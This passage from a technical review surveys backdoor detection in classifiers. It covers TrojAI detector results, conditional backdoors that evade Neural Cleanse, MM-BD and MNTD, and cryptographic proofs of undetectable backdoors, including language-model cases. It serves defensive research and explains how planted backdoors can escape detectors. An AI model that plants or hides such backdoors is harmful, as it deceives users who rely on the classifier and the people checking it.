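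The anomaly index fell as the backdoor became weaker, and at one weak setting five of the ten models scored below 2 and passed as clean. The 95% confidence interval for the share missed is 19% to 81%. Jia and colleagues plot the index against the strength of the training rather than the attack success rate, so it is unclear how much damage the missed backdoors could have done. They consider a backdoor worth detecting if its success rate is above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

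One defence has several providers repeat parts of the training and compares the resulting models. It identified 99.6% of the dishonest providers when half of the providers were dishonest. Someone who downloads a finished classifier cannot use this defence, because it requires control over the training.

### Low-success backdoors in TrojAI

TrojAI normally excluded models whose backdoors did not work well enough. Reese and colleagues describe what happened when the test team ran existing detectors on some of these rejected models.

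The first group came from the question-answering round of August 2023. To qualify for that round, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger. F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the one the attacker wanted. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

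This result and the one for Neural Cleanse can both be true because the two studies measured different things. If weak learning lowers every backdoored model's score, many of those models can fall below a fixed threshold but still score higher than most clean models. The detection rate then drops sharply, but the AUC barely changes. A defender with clean models for comparison could lower the threshold.

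The second group came from a round of large language models in April 2024. Four teams' detectors had separated the official test models perfectly. On 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as chance. Some of these backdoors may still have worked quite often, since anything below 95% counted as low.

Both groups of models started from language models trained on unlabelled text, but neither closely resembles a linear probe. The question-answering models had probably learned the backdoor in the encoder as well as the head, so a detector has more places to find traces of it. The models in the second group generate text and have no classification head.

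### A theory of detectability

The same report includes a theory from the Indiana University team about what makes a backdoor detectable. The theory treats the model's ordinary task and its backdoored task as two probability distributions over inputs and labels. The total variation distance $d$ between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same set of input–label pairs. The smaller $d$ is, the harder the backdoor is to detect.

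Let $p$ be the probability of meeting an input with the trigger in the ordinary distribution, and $q$ the probability in the backdoored one. Provided that $q$ is at least as large as $p$, the team's theorem can be rearranged to give

$$q - (1-\Delta)\,p \;\le\; d \;\le\; q$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much the outputs for such inputs differ between the two distributions. A well-chosen trigger almost never occurs naturally, so $p$ is close to zero and $d$ is close to $q$.

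For example, suppose the trigger works on every input, and the backdoored distribution contains ten inputs with the trigger for every 100 ordinary ones. Then $d$ is about 10/110, or 0.09. If the trigger works on only a tenth of the inputs and the attacker poisons those at the same rate, there is one input with the trigger for every 100 ordinary ones, and $d$ falls to 1/101, or about 0.01. These numbers are invented because the team reports no measured distances in this part of its work. The theorem doesn't give the error rate of any particular detector.

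According to the theory, a backdoor is easier to detect if slightly altered versions of the trigger also work or if the model behaves differently on some inputs without the trigger. A reliable backdoor is therefore not always easy to find. The theory also supports the suggestion that detectors did worse on longer-trained heads in round 6 because fewer words similar to the trigger set off the backdoor.

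### Triggers that work on only some inputs

Neural Cleanse searches for one change that moves more than 99% of clean images, from all classes, to the target class. Suppose the real trigger affects only one of ten equally common classes. Adding it to the clean images moves only about 10% of them, so the search has to find a larger change that also moves the rest. ABS and the row-sum test also assume that the backdoor affects many classes.

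A detector can avoid this assumption by searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for 100. This search can still fail if the trigger affects only some of the images within each class. Some detectors can still find class-specific backdoors. TrojAI's traffic-sign round of September 2022 included triggers that turned one kind of sign into another, and a team from the research institute SRI reached an AUC of 0.86 in that round.

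Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, tested detectors on backdoors of this last kind. The trigger works only if the image also has a harmless feature, such as rain in a road scene or glasses on a face. Images of any class can have this feature, so the trigger's effect does not depend on the image's class.

A strong backdoor like this can look weak in an ordinary test. Suppose 10% of the test images show rain, and the trigger works on 99% of those and 3% of the others. Its success rate over all the images is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 3%, or 12.6%, but an attacker who waits for rain will almost always succeed.

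Ma and colleagues trained networks on labeled images from MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA, a collection of faces. The trigger was a small white square, which detectors normally find easily. In some tests the attacker supplied only training data, and in others also controlled the training. Ma and colleagues tested MNTD on 128 clean and 128 backdoored models in each setting.

| Task | What the attacker controlled | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
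|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Data | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| GTSRB | Data | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| CelebA | Data | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| MNIST | Data and training | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| GTSRB | Data and training | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| CelebA | Data and training | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in both columns. Ma and colleagues say they set the threshold at the median score of the models under test. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, this would make the two error rates equal in every row, but on CelebA they differ by almost ten percentage points in one setting. The actual procedure must have been somewhat different, although this would hardly change the conclusion that detection failed.

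It is also unclear whether the condition on the trigger caused the failure. Ma and colleagues mainly blame MNTD's sensitivity to training settings, such as the number of epochs, which differed between the shadow models and the models under test. The error rates cover only conditional backdoors, so separating the two explanations would require running the same meta-classifiers on ordinary backdoors in models trained with the same varied settings.

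The explanation based on the detectors' assumptions better fits the results for Neural Cleanse and ABS. On GTSRB and CelebA, Ma and colleagues scanned five models per setting, 20 times each. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor every time, with average indices between 1.55 and 1.72, and the triggers it recovered did not resemble the white square. ABS also failed in every setting.

### Detectors that do not need a universal trigger

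MM-BD, the margin-based detector that an earlier experiment adapted for the DRUPE attack, does not require the trigger to work on every class. It searches for the largest margin that any input can give to each class $c$:

$$M_c = \max_x \Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $k$. The search needs to find only one input for each class, so the trigger's effect on typical images of other classes doesn't matter.

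Ma and colleagues ran MM-BD on ten GTSRB models with conditional backdoors. It missed three, in which the attack success rate was about 92%. The researchers then made ten more models with success rates held to about 90%, and MM-BD missed all of them.

This is a serious failure, because a backdoor that works nine times in ten is still dangerous. It also suggests that the attack success rate doesn't reliably indicate how easily MM-BD can detect a backdoor. The success rate measures how often the target class wins, whereas MM-BD measures how large the winning margin can be. An attack can therefore succeed often with only a small margin.

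Two other methods intended for class-specific backdoors did little better. SCAn, which looks for two separate groups of examples within a class of the training data, missed 62% to 90% of the poisoned datasets. Beatrix, which compares features in more detail, missed 71% to 100% in five of six settings. The exception was CelebA, where Ma and colleagues had too few clean images for Beatrix to work reliably.

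All these networks learned their features from labels. A linear probe has less freedom because the encoder's features are fixed, but it could still contain a conditional backdoor. If the encoder represents both the trigger and the second feature, each can shift the logits part of the way, so that the prediction changes only when both are present. The head can then respond less strongly to the trigger, which may make the backdoor harder to detect by weight analysis.

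A linear head also limits what MM-BD can measure. If layer normalisation gives every feature vector about the same length $R$, then, ignoring the biases,

$$M_c \le R\,\min_{k\neq c}\lVert w_c - w_k\rVert$$

If poisoning barely changes the distances between the target's row and the others, it barely changes this limit either. This is an inference from the mathematics, and none of these experiments tested a conditional or class-specific backdoor in a linear probe on a self-supervised encoder.

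### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a small pattern that steers a clean model towards a particular class because the model learned a shortcut from its training data. For instance, if most cows in the training set stand on grass, the model may learn to predict "cow" for images that contain grass. Reese and colleagues usually prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody planted the pattern.

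To look for such models, TrojAI's test team took the best detector from each team and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. The table shows the results for the language rounds.

| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half the teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, sentiment | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6, sentiment | 240 | 16 | 7% |
| 7, named entities | 192 | 8 | 4% |
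| 8, question answering | 180 | 7 | 4% |
| 9, all three tasks | 216 | 22 | 10% |

The first two rows are most relevant here, because those classifiers almost certainly consisted of a trained head on a frozen, clean language model. These percentages show that different teams' detectors often made mistakes on the same clean models, but they are not the false positive rate of any single detector.

The test team then compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In round 5, half of the misjudged models had been trained on Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food, one of 11 datasets. Those reviews may contain misleading shortcuts, or they may differ enough from the other datasets that the detectors' usual assumptions fail, but the team did not determine which.

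In several rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger adversarial training, even though NIST meant this training to reduce such mistakes. However, the team tested each setting separately, and some differences will appear by chance across many tests. The team also didn't establish that the misjudged models had natural backdoors.

In a second experiment, the test team searched for them directly in traffic-sign classifiers trained with labels, designing patches to cause consistent misclassification in clean models and in backdoored ones. Large patches often worked well on both, presumably because a large patch can act as the main sign in the picture. The more important test used small patches on the sign itself, like TrojAI's real triggers. In some backdoored models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Otherwise, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time,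 whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The success rate of a recovered trigger can help distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural one, but only if the planted one is strong. A recovered patch that works 60% of the time could come from a weak planted backdoor or a natural one.

It may be impossible to tell from a linear probe's weights whether its training data was poisoned. A head trained on clean pictures of cows on grass and a head trained on poisoned labels can both end up with large weights on the same feature. A user who wants a safe classifier should worry about both, since an attacker can exploit either, but finding such a weight would not prove that the supplier did anything wrong.

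### How many alarms are correct

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a share $\pi$ of models have backdoors, and a detector flags a share $t$ of the backdoored models and a share $u$ of the clean ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)u}$$

If 100 out of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 of the backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The next table shows what happens if either rate changes.

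| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |

Catching every backdoor barely improves the reliability of an alarm, while reducing the false positive rate to 1% triples it. If a detector missed half the backdoors because they are weak, only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

Running a second detector on the flagged models could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same 90% and 5% rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models but only about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. The TrojAI results suggest that the improvement would be smaller in practice, because several teams' detectors wrongly flagged many of the same clean models.

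A frozen encoder makes it easier to measure the false positive rate directly, because the user can train clean heads on it and count how many the detector flags. If it flags none of 59 independently trained heads, the user can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 heads without a false alarm. These bounds apply only to clean heads trained on similar data, and the supplier's data may contain different shortcuts.

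## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical detector can do better than guessing whether there is a backdoor. This is a stronger result than showing that one detector misses a backdoor, because a better detector might still find it. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. They also depend on what the attacker can change, so not all of them apply to a poisoned head on a clean encoder.

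### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. An honest company runs an agreed training procedure and returns a model $M$. A dishonest one returns a backdoored model $\tilde M$ and keeps a secret key, which lets it change any input slightly so that the model's label flips. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

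$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde M)=1] - \Pr[A(M)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The test $A$ outputs 1 when it flags a model. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, which sets the size of the problem. As $n$ grows, $\varepsilon$ must shrink faster than one over any power of $n$. The two probabilities are the test's true positive rate and false positive rate, so its AUC cannot exceed $0.5 + \varepsilon$.

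Under black-box undetectability, the test can only query the model, as MNTD does. White-box undetectability is stronger because the test also receives the weights, which Neural Cleanse and weight analysis need.

Both definitions compare models drawn at random from two training procedures. They do not cover a defender who can compare the particular model's weights directly with those of a clean copy.

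### The two theorems of 2022

The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor with any training procedure. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's, even when given the weights, so trigger inversion would fail too. But someone who reads the weights may notice the backdoor, because the attacker has to add a component that checks for a digital signature in the input.

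A linear head on a clean encoder cannot implement this component. The head computes only one weighted sum per class, whereas even the compact signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues describe takes a four-layer network.

The white-box theorem covers a specific kind of model, called random Fourier features:

$$M(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

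The training procedure draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and then learns only the weights $w_i$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor in this model that no efficient test can detect, even one that has access to all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain high-dimensional lattice problems are hard, an assumption also used in much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

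They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assuming that Sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of telling whether random high-dimensional data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

### An honest head on tampered features

The white-box theorem is the result closest to classifiers built on self-supervised encoders. The cosines turn an input into a vector of features, as an encoder does, and the weights $w_i$ form a linear head. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the features, then trains the head honestly on clean data. The backdoored classifier has the form $h(\tilde f(x))$, as it does after a release-phase attack.

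Training the head honestly does not make the tampering detectable. If an efficient test could distinguish classifiers built on tampered features from those built on genuine ones, a defender could identify tampered features by training a head on them and running the test. The proof rules out such a test by showing that no efficient algorithm can distinguish tampered features from genuine ones. The same argument would apply to a self-supervised encoder if altered encoders were indistinguishable from honestly trained ones.

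Nobody has proved that backdoors in self-supervised encoders are undetectable. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues requires an exact description of the honest features, which is available when a random number generator produces those features. A learned encoder's weights come from training on real data, and no formula describes their distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave networks trained by gradient descent as an open problem. Known attacks on real encoders can leave obvious traces, such as the nearly identical features that DECREE finds in encoders backdoored with BadEncoder.

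The backdoor in the white-box theorem may also give the attacker little extra power, although the tampering is still undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### Extensions to deeper networks

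Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers. The attacker changes only how the matrix is generated and trains the other layers honestly. Even a test with unlimited computing time gains an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers, this bound is 0.1, which would limit the AUC to about 0.6.

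For any input, the key to their backdoor gives a different input to which the model assigns almost the same output. An attacker could use this to disguise one input as another, whereas a trigger might send images to a target class. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. It does not cover models that learn their first layer, as self-supervised image encoders normally do.

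Kalavasis and colleagues had earlier used program obfuscation to extend the white-box result to some deeper networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far from practical and that even the honest models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) leave a pre-trained image encoder unchanged and edit the weights of the head, the fully connected layers above it. They claim that the backdoor is provably undetectable in ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers, even with white-box access, assuming that Sparse PCA is computationally hard.

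The claim depends on what counts as a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to the edited weights and compare the result with a clean classifier whose weights contain similar noise. They argue that the noisy clean classifier is harmless because it gives the same predictions as the original, provided the original's winning margins are large enough. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training would not produce such weights. A defender who expects an ordinary trained head might therefore detect the noise, although the same test would also flag harmless noisy models.

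Eggen and colleagues propose an attack that avoids this noise and changes only the output layer of the finished network. Detecting it would require telling apart two unknown distributions of trained weights. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice but do not prove it.

Both attacks matter to someone who receives a finished head from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier can edit the weights directly. An attacker who only contributes poisoned examples to someone else's training set has no such access.

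### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when defence is possible. They define a game for functions that sort inputs into two classes:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $g$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $g^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $g$ on $x^*$ but may disagree with $g$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
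4. The defender receives either $g$ with a random input or $g^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender therefore judges an input with access to the model, instead of judging the model alone. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because the 2022 theorems had shown that judging the model alone can be impossible. The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it freely could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable.

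With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with probability

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complex the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Defence is reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

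The defender's winning strategy is to label a small random sample with the suspect function, train a new function on those labels and check whether the two agree on the input in question. A sample of $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any input on which $g$ and $g^*$ disagree, so training usually recovers the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

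For example, a two-class linear head on a fixed encoder with 768 features has a VC dimension of at most 769, so a guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be well below 0.13%. One of Shen and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.09 percentage points, so it changed at least 1.09% of the predictions. The theorem would give no guarantee at that level, but it describes the worst case, so relearning the head might still work in practice.

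The difference between heads and encoders is sharper when the defender's computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. Linear functions of fixed features are efficiently learnable, so they are also efficiently defendable. But if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can reliably win against arbitrary polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so an attacker who can rewrite a whole encoder has options that an attacker limited to a linear head does not.

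For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can check how deep in the tree the input ends up, instead of using learning. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must use an unusually deep branch in either the original tree or the altered one, and ordinary inputs rarely reach such branches. No similar rule is known for neural networks.

A user can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible when the true labels have a suitable structure, such as being nearly a linear function of the input. In that case, the defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers at other, random points, where a backdoor is unlikely to be active. The method needs no access to the weights. Image classes are not nearly linear functions of pixels, so this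 result does not directly cover image classifiers.

### Backdoors that enter through poisoned labels

None of the undetectability proofs covers an attacker who can only poison a small share of the labelled data. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that such attacks would probably be detectable, citing methods for finding statistical traces of poisoning. That is weak evidence that someone with only the finished classifier could detect them, because some of these methods, such as spectral signatures, need the training data.

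Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more specific result. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If information about $V$ reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the attacker's training procedure must learn $V$ from those examples. A defender with a similar labelled sample can run the same procedure and learn $V$ equally well. For instance, if the backdoor activates on 95% of inputs with the trigger and 2% of inputs without it, the defender can expect a trigger detector with the same rates. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

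Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighting of all 16 positions, neither set of models did better than chance.

This rules out a cryptographic barrier to learning the trigger rule, but it doesn't give the defender a way to detect the backdoor. The defender needs representative inputs already labelled as containing the trigger or not, and someone who has just downloaded a classifier has none. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO to find such inputs for backdoors that required several words to appear together. This worked for up to eight words, although it often took more examples. With ten words, it mostly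 failed. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, which an attacker who supplies both images and labels might try.

The theory therefore leaves open whether a detector can reliably find downstream-phase attacks. For a linear head on a clean encoder, no theorem rules out or guarantees reliable detection.

Detection would be hard to guarantee even without cryptography, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose honest training gives each of the 768 weights in the target class's row an independent normal variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, and poisoning shifts the row by $3\sigma$ in one direction. A defender who knows the direction can measure the shift along it and reach an AUC of 0.98. If the defender doesn't know the direction and every direction is equally likely, the best test is the row's squared distance from the honest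 average. Poisoning raises this distance by $9\sigma^2$ on average, but its standard deviation among honest heads is about $39\sigma^2$, so the AUC is only 0.56.

Such a small shift could still be enough for a working backdoor if the encoder responds strongly to the trigger. But real triggers produce some directions more often than others, and a defender who has the encoder can search for the directions that small patches or inserted words produce. Nobody has proved how hard that search is for an ordinary self-supervised encoder.
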